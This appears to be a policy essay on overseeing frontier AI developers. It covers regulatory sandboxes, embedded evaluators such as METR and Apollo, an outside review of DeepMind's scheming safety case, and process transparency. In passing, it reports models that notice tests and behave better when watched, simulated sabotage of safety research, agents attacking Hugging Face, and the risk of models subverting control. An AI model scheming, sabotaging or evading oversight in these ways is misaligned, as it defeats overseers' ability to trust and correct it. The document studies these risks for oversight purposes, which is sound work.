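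A separate team could decide whether to suspend a test or accept its results without consulting the officials who advised the company. The EU's rules involve data protection and other authorities when a project falls within their remit, so more than one authority oversees some projects. The preamble also allows an independent body to evaluate the sandboxes but does not require it, and a review every few years would come too late to correct a lenient judgement about one product.

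Fees threaten independence less in a regulatory sandbox than when a developer pays a private reviewer. European authorities can charge larger companies only what a service costs, so they make no profit from repeat business. They may still want impressive participants, because a busy sandbox looks successful. Governments could reduce this incentive by judging sandboxes on the problems they find and the rules they clarify rather than on how many companies take part.

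### Who gets in

Admitting only some companies to a sandbox can give them an advantage over competitors. Participants get free or cheap expert advice, early knowledge of how the regulator thinks and a credential to show investors. Rejected firms get none of this, even if the regulator turned them away only because the sandbox was full.

The EU's common criteria and right of appeal make favouritism harder, and priority for small companies helps those least able to pay for lawyers. But the criteria are so broad that almost any company can claim its project is novel and good for society, so an official who wanted to favour a particular company could probably justify admitting it. Publishing the reasons for each admission, along with anonymised reasons for rejections, would make a pattern of favouritism easier to spot.

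Sharing lessons from the sandbox would reduce the advantage further. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, promises in its guide *AI regulatory sandboxes* that these lessons will be available to all AI innovators. This will be hard to do well if companies refuse to publish their exit reports. An authority can still publish its interpretation of the law, which is what most competitors need, without revealing the participant's code and business plans.

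Regulators will learn less about large companies from a sandbox that favours small ones. Favouring small companies makes sense if the aim is to help start-ups, but the few companies that build frontier models create some of the largest risks. An authority that wants to learn about those companies would have to reserve places for them or use its compulsory powers.

### Too few officials

Supervising a test takes more expertise and time than answering a company's letter. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists capacity among the main challenges for member states, along with coordination and making sandboxes attractive to companies. The Act requires countries to give their authorities sufficient resources, but that doesn't guarantee they can find staff who understand both AI and the law.

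Even the EU's central team is small. Stan reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its new powers began. If one sandbox project occupied three of them full time, a twelfth of the unit would be unavailable for other work. That work includes checking developers that have not volunteered for supervision, who may need it most.

Joint sandboxes, which the EU's rules encourage, would let several countries share specialists. Authorities can also use existing testing centres and limit the number of projects. They could save more time by focusing on questions that many companies share, since one clear answer might prevent dozens of separate enquiries. The worst choice would be to admit many companies and supervise them lightly, because the companies would be protected from fines while the regulator learned little.

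### Competition between sandboxes

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may get more resources than others and that AI providers might choose less stringent sandboxes. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". Banks once looked for the most generous credit-rating agency in a similar way.

One EU rule makes arbitrage more tempting. Participation in any country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects across the Union. This spares companies from repeating the process in each of the 27 member states, but it also means that a company could get an exit report from a lenient authority and use it in all the others.

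The detailed rules are meant to prevent this by setting common criteria and standard templates, and authorities may depart from the templates only where strictly necessary. This will make the paperwork similar, but it can't ensure that two authorities ask equally hard questions. The bodies that later certify products don't have to accept an exit report's conclusions. They could give less weight to reports from authorities that repeatedly missed problems, but only if someone tracked what happened to the products afterwards.

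American states have no common rules for sandboxes, but their agreements usually apply only within their own borders, so a company that wants customers in Utah has to meet Utah's terms. Utah may still offer generous terms to attract jobs, and other states may copy them. Competition between states can also be useful while nobody knows which conditions work best. One state might require doctors to review 250 prescriptions and another 2,500, but they would learn from the difference only if both counted errors the same way and published the results.

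## Collaborative review and reviewers working inside companies

In a regulatory sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on the terms of a test before it starts. Developers have begun to make similar agreements with private evaluators, and since October 2026 some of these evaluators have worked inside the companies they review. The two sides negotiate the scope, access and reporting. No law sets these terms, so the contracts are good evidence of each side's bargaining power.

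### Why testing finished models was not enough

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI began sharing early versions with them at the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) let developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. As late as September 2026, Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

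More time with the model would have helped, but Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise before a company releases a model, while using it internally. For example, a model that worked against its developer might tamper with its successor's training long before the public could use either model.

Safety also depends on the company's procedures. A model that occasionally misbehaves may do little damage if monitors cover every copy of it and staff respond quickly, but it could do much more if the monitoring has gaps. An evaluator who can only send the model questions learns nothing about these gaps.

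Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors in Apollo's tests, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and once greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. An evaluator inside the company can also examine records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

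Government institutes face similar limits, since they test models under voluntary agreements. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among its outside testers and said such testers had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company, gave four models the role of a research assistant there, and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use. This method can reveal a tendency to sabotage, but it can't show whether a real company's monitors would notice the sabotage.

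### The pledges of September 2026

Developers found these arguments much harder to ignore after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising the same.

An employee can read internal discussions, ask a colleague about something odd and investigate further based on the answer, whereas a contractor usually sees only what the contract lists. The promise of employee-like access therefore implied that evaluators could find problems that neither they nor the company had thought to put in the contract.

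Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a safety test was badly designed, since publishing it would mostly embarrass the company.

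On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It hoped to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but a team that uses Anthropic's computers, office and internal tools can't be operationally independent of Anthropic while it is there.

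Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But the examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't end an inspection by asking them to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government support could make the comparison more accurate if it gave evaluators the right to stay even if the developer wanted them to leave.

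### What the agreements contain

METR has six people at Anthropic, and EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, a change from the older terms under which METR published the review by Jurkovic and colleagues on 20 October. Those terms let Anthropic block publication altogether.

OpenAI's four agreements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divide the work between specialists:

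- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert human control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

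The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, mainly using details from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the contract terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The payment entries for METR come from its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
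|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | METR staff, starting with one training run | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | The internal workings of models |
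| Questions | Began with how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Four agreed questions about subversion | METR sets priorities within the selected run | How well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs |
| Payment | None | — | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| Redaction and veto | No veto, but Anthropic can redact sensitive information | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and there are limits on using staff remarks | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
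| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | Findings, after redaction | A public report, with the full version for a board committee | Findings as the work progresses |

Anthropic has no veto, but this gives reviewers less freedom than it suggests because Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive. EconoTimes describes redactions within categories set in advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment after the announcement, describes a broader right to redact any non-public information, which Anthropic used extensively.

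An odder restriction in Transluce's agreement bars its staff from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they will study at least one. Learning about these models was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. The ban means the public may learn little about the risks that Transluce is unusually well placed to see, although the board committee will get an unredacted report.

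Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should include a temporary ban on buying an assessor.

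### What employees can tell an evaluator

Conversations with employees may be the most valuable thing an embedded evaluator gets. Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which records are incomplete. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Under its contract with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the contract calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

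There are good reasons for a rule of this kind. An engineer might be wrong about another team's work, or repeat a rumour. Employees may also speak more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a public report. An evaluator who has to look for independent proof will often produce a better report than one who relies on an anonymous quotation.

But the rule also lets OpenAI confirm good news more readily than bad. Suppose employees tell Apollo 20 important things, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying. OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones and 4 of the worrying ones, and Apollo proves 3 of the remaining 6. Its report can include 10 reassuring facts but only 7 worrying ones. Apollo could use its right to disclose refusals to warn readers that something was missing, though they might not learn what.

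A request for confirmation could also expose the person who spoke to Apollo. If only two engineers know about a problem, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned it. Apollo may then have to choose between protecting an employee and publishing an important fact. To avoid this, Apollo could send requests to a board committee that could investigate without telling the employee's managers exactly what prompted the question.

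OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If an employee outside the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but is much less useful to a worried employee who wants to approach the evaluator privately.

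These rules became more sensitive that autumn because OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers. Korbak links his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI cites its policies on sensitive information.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not a neutral observer. But his concern applies even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because a justified dismissal can still make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators. A company could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may share, and by letting someone outside management review any punishment for talking to an evaluator.

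### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's first agreements fall short of "employee-like access". Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wants to retreat from it quietly. Korbak has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of his complaint.

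OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord. This claim is plausible because the commitments in the Accord were much more limited than Altman's.

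OpenAI has reasonable grounds for starting small. Internal messages contain personal information and other companies' secrets, and a badly planned programme could leak them. OpenAI may also learn from the first projects which restrictions are unnecessary. But these are reasons to start gradually, and Altman's pledge was about what the programme would eventually become. A dated plan for widening access would show whether OpenAI still intends to keep that pledge.

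In September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it accepted a pilot with OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Apollo calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, which is fair. Apollo probably learned more by accepting than by refusing, but OpenAI also got Apollo's name on a programme that doesn't meet the standard Apollo had just set.

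### Which terms change the balance of power

If reviewers have the right to publish without approval, the developer can't suppress an unfavorable review. It can still delay the review or remove evidence from it, but readers will at least see the conclusion and can ask why the evidence is missing.

The right to report refusals is also valuable. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider how a refusal will look. In the bargaining example, this would leave the developer worse off if the two sides failed to agree, and so improve the evaluator's terms. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which it regards as an essential part of its agreement.

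It can also help if reviewers are able to bypass management. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete report. This matters most for redacted findings, because someone outside management can check whether the information needed to be kept secret. However, the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent.

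METR's freedom to set priorities within a training run is more useful than an agreed list of questions, because evaluators often discover what matters only after seeing some data. METR can follow an unexpected result within the chosen run without negotiating a new contract, but it would need OpenAI's agreement to follow the same problem into another run.

Several other terms leave the developer in charge. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper concerns, but OpenAI could also use vague security grounds to exclude an unusually persistent critic. This would be harder if OpenAI had to give a written reason for each rejection, which Transluce could publish in general terms.

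The length of the projects may matter even more. Transluce has six weeks, including the end-of-year holidays. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will probably be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the broader assessment, so it could lose access that it badly wants if the report is critical. This pressure would be much weaker if the two sides signed the second agreement before Transluce submitted its first report.

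An embedded evaluator's main power is to tell people what it found, and its credibility depends on how freely it can explain its evidence. No combination of publication and access rights lets an evaluator stop a training run or make a company fix a problem.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

Evaluators can also collaborate with a developer without working inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a much looser arrangement, in which reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

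The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. The project involved SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public material.

DeepMind's argument concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could both conceal its actions as well as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If the premises were right, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming.

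The reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit and the tests as thoughtful, but found that important terms had no clear meaning. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths in a single incident. The safety case also covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify whether this meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument when deciding to deploy the model.

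They also challenged the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody had tried to hide.

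The Knight Capital loss would not count as severe under the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, though the CrowdStrike losses would. Both were also accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could cause similar damage deliberately. But they do weaken DeepMind's premise that human employees under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In its safety case, DeepMind inferred from this premise that a model would need extraordinary stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found only a short analogy in support of this claim, with no worked examples or formal analysis.

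The reviewers were also concerned about how long the argument would remain valid. Developers want models to understand their own circumstances because this makes the models more useful. DeepMind may therefore be working to improve some of the abilities that its safety case relies on models lacking. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what evidence would invalidate it.

They recommend that reviewers obtain:

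- the decision that the safety case is meant to support;
- precise definitions of the harm and of an acceptable level of safety;
- a description of the system, including its tools and safeguards, and of where people will use it;
- the developer's analysis of what could go wrong;
- a justification for how long the conclusions should last.

Reviewers should also work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and compare the result with the developer's analysis. They should then look for reasons each step of the argument might fail. The team also tried a formal method for weighing evidence and found that it sharpened their thinking but did not produce directly useful results.

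The review took about four person-months of work, while Apollo's team at OpenAI could put in 24 if all six members worked full time. Outsiders can evidently find serious gaps in an argument with this little labor. But the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had done the missing analysis and kept it private or had never done it, whereas an embedded evaluator could ask to see it.

This kind of review also depends on developers publishing their arguments. A detailed safety case gives critics much more to examine than a short assurance does. Unless customers or regulators penalise vagueness, companies that publish detailed cases may attract most of the criticism and decide to publish less.

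### When access is not evidence

Brookings, a US think tank, summed up a common objection to the September pledges in the title of an article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator can work in a company's office for months and still produce a report from which the public learns very little.

Having access to a model doesn't give reviewers a good method for testing it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they examine. EconoTimes reports that she also warned about inconsistent methods, which make results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model might also underestimate what an agent could do, because better surrounding software can sometimes help a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

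A narrow review can't support a broad conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has one serious problem, which is equally likely to be in any of ten places. An evaluator checks one place perfectly and finds nothing. The chance that the company has the problem falls only to about 47%. If the company chose that place because it already knew the problem wasn't there, the chance stays at 50%.

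Assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is probably better than having METR assess one chosen at random, since a large run may be more likely to produce new and dangerous behaviour. Still, a clean report on one run would not show that OpenAI's other runs were safe, and many people will read only a headline saying that outside experts reviewed the company. An evaluator can reduce the risk of misleading them by stating what it did not examine next to its main conclusion, where a journalist is likely to see it.

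### The costs of working closely with developers

Evaluators inside companies can learn things that no outsider could, but they also have more to lose from a bad relationship. METR has been unusually frank about this. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes its pilot with four companies, METR admitted that it had let companies drop out silently partly because it needed strong working relationships with them. It also set a high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies.

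METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that wasn't solidly defensible or particularly relevant to its conclusions. A careful reviewer might do this even without pressure from the company, but might be less careful about leaving out a weakly supported compliment, because nobody at the company would complain. METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to describe these compromises makes those conclusions more credible. But the compromises also show that a donor-funded evaluator with a strong reputation can feel pressure to accommodate developers.

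Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on testing methods to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether the company's training encourages subversion. That experience should help it find weak points quickly, but familiarity might also make it less likely to question the approach the two groups studied together. People who share an office for four months may come to trust each other's explanations, even when nobody tries to influence the result.

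Regular rotation of staff would reduce this risk, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that makes embedded evaluators valuable. It might be better to have a second team, with no ties to the developer, challenge the first team's reasoning before publication. The second team would need to see the unredacted evidence under strict confidentiality, but not an office or a long relationship with the company. The DeepMind review suggests that a small group could do much of this work in a few months, which would be too slow for some releases but reasonable for a yearly assessment.

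The extra knowledge is probably worth these drawbacks for problems that arise during training or internal use, because outsiders may have no other way to detect those problems. The case for embedded assessments is weaker when independent researchers could test the same thing on a public model. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight, and plans to keep doing fully public research and investigating incidents. This work also gives evaluators a better fallback if a developer withdraws their access.

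## Process transparency and what it achieves

Reviewers can rarely publish everything they see inside an AI developer, but they can often disclose how they did the review. Process transparency means telling readers who paid for a review, what the reviewers examined, what the developer refused to show them and what it removed from their report.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a bank's network and concludes that it can't. If the evaluator publishes only this verdict, readers have to take it on trust. With process transparency, they might also learn that the evaluator had three days, asked for a version of the model without safeguards and didn't get one. They could then treat the verdict as weak evidence, even without seeing the tests.

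Evidence transparency would go further. The evaluator would publish the tasks, the model's attempts and the scores, so other experts could judge for themselves. Cotra describes the aim as sharing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would rely much less on their judgement. Even committed evaluators hold some things back. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

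An evaluator could also give its full findings to a regulator in confidence. The regulator might act on details that would be dangerous to publish, but the public couldn't tell whether it had acted. An evaluator can combine these approaches, for example by publishing its verdict and process and giving the evidence only to the regulator.

### What a process statement contains

A full process statement would tell readers:

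- who chose the reviewer and who paid for the work;
- what conflicts of interest the reviewers have;
- which questions they set out to answer;
- what access they requested and what the developer refused;
- how much time they had;
- how the scope changed, and at whose request;
- how the developer commented on the draft, and what the reviewers changed in response;
- what the developer redacted, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

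Reviewers already publish some details of their process. METR's policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Jurkovic and colleagues warned at the top of their review that they had relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report and that their work was "relatively lightweight". They also disclosed that Anthropic's feedback had led to minor changes in wording and some improvements in method.

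Official guidance covers less. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, proposes that all evaluators state, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It does not specifically mention access that the developer refused or passages that the developer removed. These omissions matter most when an evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation.

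Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers list whatever they did not examine and explain how each gap limits the conclusion. Without the explanation, a reader may not know whether a missing file was trivial or could have changed the verdict.

### Different details for different readers

Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered reporting, which gives some readers more detail than others. ISED's post suggests three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. If an evaluator finds a way round a model's safeguards, the developer needs the exact technique to fix the problem. A government institute might receive it under secure conditions. The public could learn that the weakness exists and how the evaluator looked for it, but not how to exploit it.

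Tiers make it harder to justify withholding something from everyone just because it is too sensitive to publish. But they can also become an excuse for giving the public very little. A short public statement of what each audience received would help readers notice if this happened.

The "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose would matter most when the evidence is reassuring but incomplete. Suppose a reviewer needs four sets of records to check a safeguard, and the developer supplies only three. If those three show no problems, a reviewer who can only pass or fail the safeguard may feel obliged to pass it.

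The effect of adding "insufficient evidence" as a third option depends on how customers and regulators treat it. If they treat it as a pass, the developer loses nothing by withholding records. If they treat it as a failure, a timid reviewer might use it to avoid a difficult judgement. Requiring reviewers to name the missing evidence, at least in general terms, would discourage this.

### METR's October 2026 approach

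METR first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and that nobody should describe the work as an audit. OpenAI chose to publish some of the limits on the testing, and readers would not otherwise have known that the testers could not retrain GPT-4 and had not had access to the final version.

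METR could say more by the time it evaluated GPT-5. Sato, commenting online on METR's behalf, listed the redacted material: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it had affected METR's conclusions.

METR set out its current approach on 14 October 2026. Under this approach, a developer may refuse access or redact a report, but METR may tell readers that the developer did so and describe the effect. METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, open with a summary of METR's rights and of how much the redactions mattered. One also has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, which readers needed because Anthropic had redacted so much.

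A summary of redactions is useful even when there is nothing to report, as Jurkovic and colleagues showed by including one. If reviewers mentioned redactions only when they objected to them, readers couldn't tell a complete report from one whose reviewers had decided not to complain. METR's early 2026 pilot with four companies partly had this problem. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note.

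METR still has to judge whether a finding depends significantly on redacted material, and another careful reviewer might disagree. METR could make this judgement more useful by stating whether it would have reached the same conclusion from the published evidence alone.

OpenAI has accepted similar terms from Apollo Research. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has the right to explain the effect of redactions. This protects readers better than the limit on requests, because OpenAI could probably find another reason for most redactions it wanted.

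### When silence counts against a company

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will disclose even unflattering facts without a law requiring it.

Suppose readers know that five developers have each had a review. The developers refused 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of their reviewers' requests, and each can decide whether to let its reviewer publish the number. If all five stay silent, readers assume that each refused the average, which is 2. The developers that refused 0 and 1 would look better if they published, so they do. Readers now assume that each of the other three refused 3. The developer that refused 2 therefore publishes, and then so does the one that refused 3. Only the developer that refused 4 is left, so readers can infer its number even if it stays silent.

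The argument requires truthful disclosures. This is fairly plausible for AI reviews, because the reviewer makes the statement and the developer knows what happened. But mistakes are likely to favour the developer, because it will probably object if a reviewer invents a refusal, while an omitted refusal may go unnoticed.

Disclosure also works only if publishing does developers little harm. Suppose publishing hurts a developer slightly more than one additional refusal would. In the example, the developers that refused 0 and 1 still publish, but the other three don't. Readers assume that each of the three refused 3 requests, so the developer that refused 4 looks better than it should.

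Disclosing facts about the review process usually does a developer less harm than disclosing the evidence. Anthropic keeps information about its computing power and training private partly for commercial reasons, but a competitor would learn little from hearing that a reviewer had asked for it. However, METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

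Readers must also know that there is something to disclose. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without readers knowing it had taken part. Suppose ten developers don't appear in a report, nine because they never joined and one because it left after a bad result. Readers who can't tell them apart should put only a 10% chance on any one of them having withdrawn. An evaluator could make withdrawals visible by naming the participants before the work starts.

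Readers may know that something is missing but not why. A developer might withhold a document because it is damaging, or because it contains personal data or a valuable training method. If most redactions have innocent explanations, readers shouldn't assume that a particular one hides something damaging. A reviewer who has seen the material can explain how much it matters, even if the developer's motive remains unclear.

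The argument depends on readers being sceptical, and many aren't. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information tended to assume that what the other player was hiding was better than it was. Regulators and insurers may do better, since their job is to ask what is missing.

Some facts about the review process reach the general public. Chan and Huamani (2026) told Associated Press readers in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* how METR is funded and that one of its assessments drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. This gave readers some basis for judging the review, but nobody knows how many changed their minds because of it.

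Finally, process transparency works only if the developer cares what readers conclude. The Belfer Center found no adequate public response to most of the significant risks that evaluators reported. If developers can often ignore a published danger, they can probably ignore a published refusal too. Silence is likely to harm a developer only when someone can act on it, such as an insurer that can charge more or a large customer that can buy from another developer.

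Developers therefore can't be relied on to volunteer the details of every review. Requiring reviewers to announce each review at the start and publish a standard statement at the end would make some of the missing premises true, but it couldn't make readers care.

### The benefits, and the evidence for them

The most direct benefit is that refusing access becomes more embarrassing for developers, as OpenAI may find if Transluce reports its refusals. This benefit is still mostly theoretical. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November although it knew that METR could disclose the redactions, so the risk of embarrassment is not always enough to stop a developer from withholding information. Anthropic might have redacted more without that risk.

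Process statements also let readers compare reviews, and there is some evidence that this works in practice. Readers can see that Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, while METR's later team had weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. Without that information, they might give the two reviews equal weight. They might also misread the redactions, since Anthropic made none in the earlier review and many in the later one, where the team had seen far more and there was more to redact.

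Readers also need details of the method to compare test scores. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, but its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. A model that scores 87 is not clearly better. If one evaluator allowed several attempts at each question and another allowed only one, the difference in scores might not reflect any difference between the models.

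Lenient reviewers should also become easier to spot, because one that repeatedly asked for little, accepted short deadlines and adopted every change the developer suggested would begin to stand out. But this is only an argument, and the experience in Gujarat suggests that it has limits. It was well known there that plants chose and paid their auditors, but researchers had to recheck the pollution readings to find out how many were false. A process statement can show that a reviewer was in a position to be lenient, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular judgement was too generous. Cotra's argument that transparency exposes overly friendly evaluators depends on the evaluators publishing their evidence as well as their methods.

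Publishing good terms can turn them into precedents. A reviewer that wants the right to disclose refusals can point to a developer that has already granted it. METR's history fits this account. METR began with no right to disclose its findings, later had to submit some reports to companies for approval, and did not need their approval for the pilot. A month after METR published its October approach, Apollo and Transluce had the right to report some of OpenAI's refusals.

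The evidence is circumstantial, because the attack on Hugging Face and political pressure were pushing developers in the same direction. It would also be more convincing if an obscure evaluator got the same terms, since METR and Apollo are well known. Bad terms can become precedents too, because other developers can now read that Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models and ask their own reviewers to accept one.

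### The costs of disclosing the process

A developer that expects a reviewer to report refusals may try to avoid having to refuse. Suppose a reviewer wants ten things and the developer is willing to provide eight. If the reviewer asks for all ten, it will report two refusals. If the developer persuades it during early discussions to ask for only five, it will truthfully report that the developer granted every request, although it saw less. A process statement should therefore cover requests that the reviewer made before signing the contract.

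The developer might also stay out of the review altogether. METR offered companies a silent exit from its pilot, which suggests that it worried about scaring them off. But Anthropic gave METR much greater access in the same month that METR set out its new disclosure terms. Anthropic was under unusual public pressure at the time, so its decision doesn't show how a more reluctant developer would respond.

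Sometimes it may be worth accepting less disclosure in return for more access. If a reviewer's main task is to help a company find and fix flaws, a confidential review could prevent more harm than a public one with less access. The trade is much harder to defend if the company plans to use the review to reassure the public.

Developers may also avoid learning about risks that they would have to disclose. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR raised this problem in its proposal for developers to share more about their training and internal models. The problem is probably smaller for facts about the process, since a developer can report that it denied a request without investigating anything. But a developer might still avoid writing down an awkward analysis if it expected a reviewer to ask for it.

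Reporting a refusal too precisely can also give away a secret. If a reviewer wrote that a developer had refused to discuss a particular new training method, competitors would learn that the method existed. Describing the withheld material by category would usually avoid this, though readers would learn almost nothing from a category as broad as "technical information".

Publishing a developer's comments on a draft could make those comments less useful. An engineer who expects to be quoted might send the draft to a lawyer rather than admit, as they might in private, that a test was badly designed. Publishing only a summary of the comments and the resulting changes would preserve some of that frankness.

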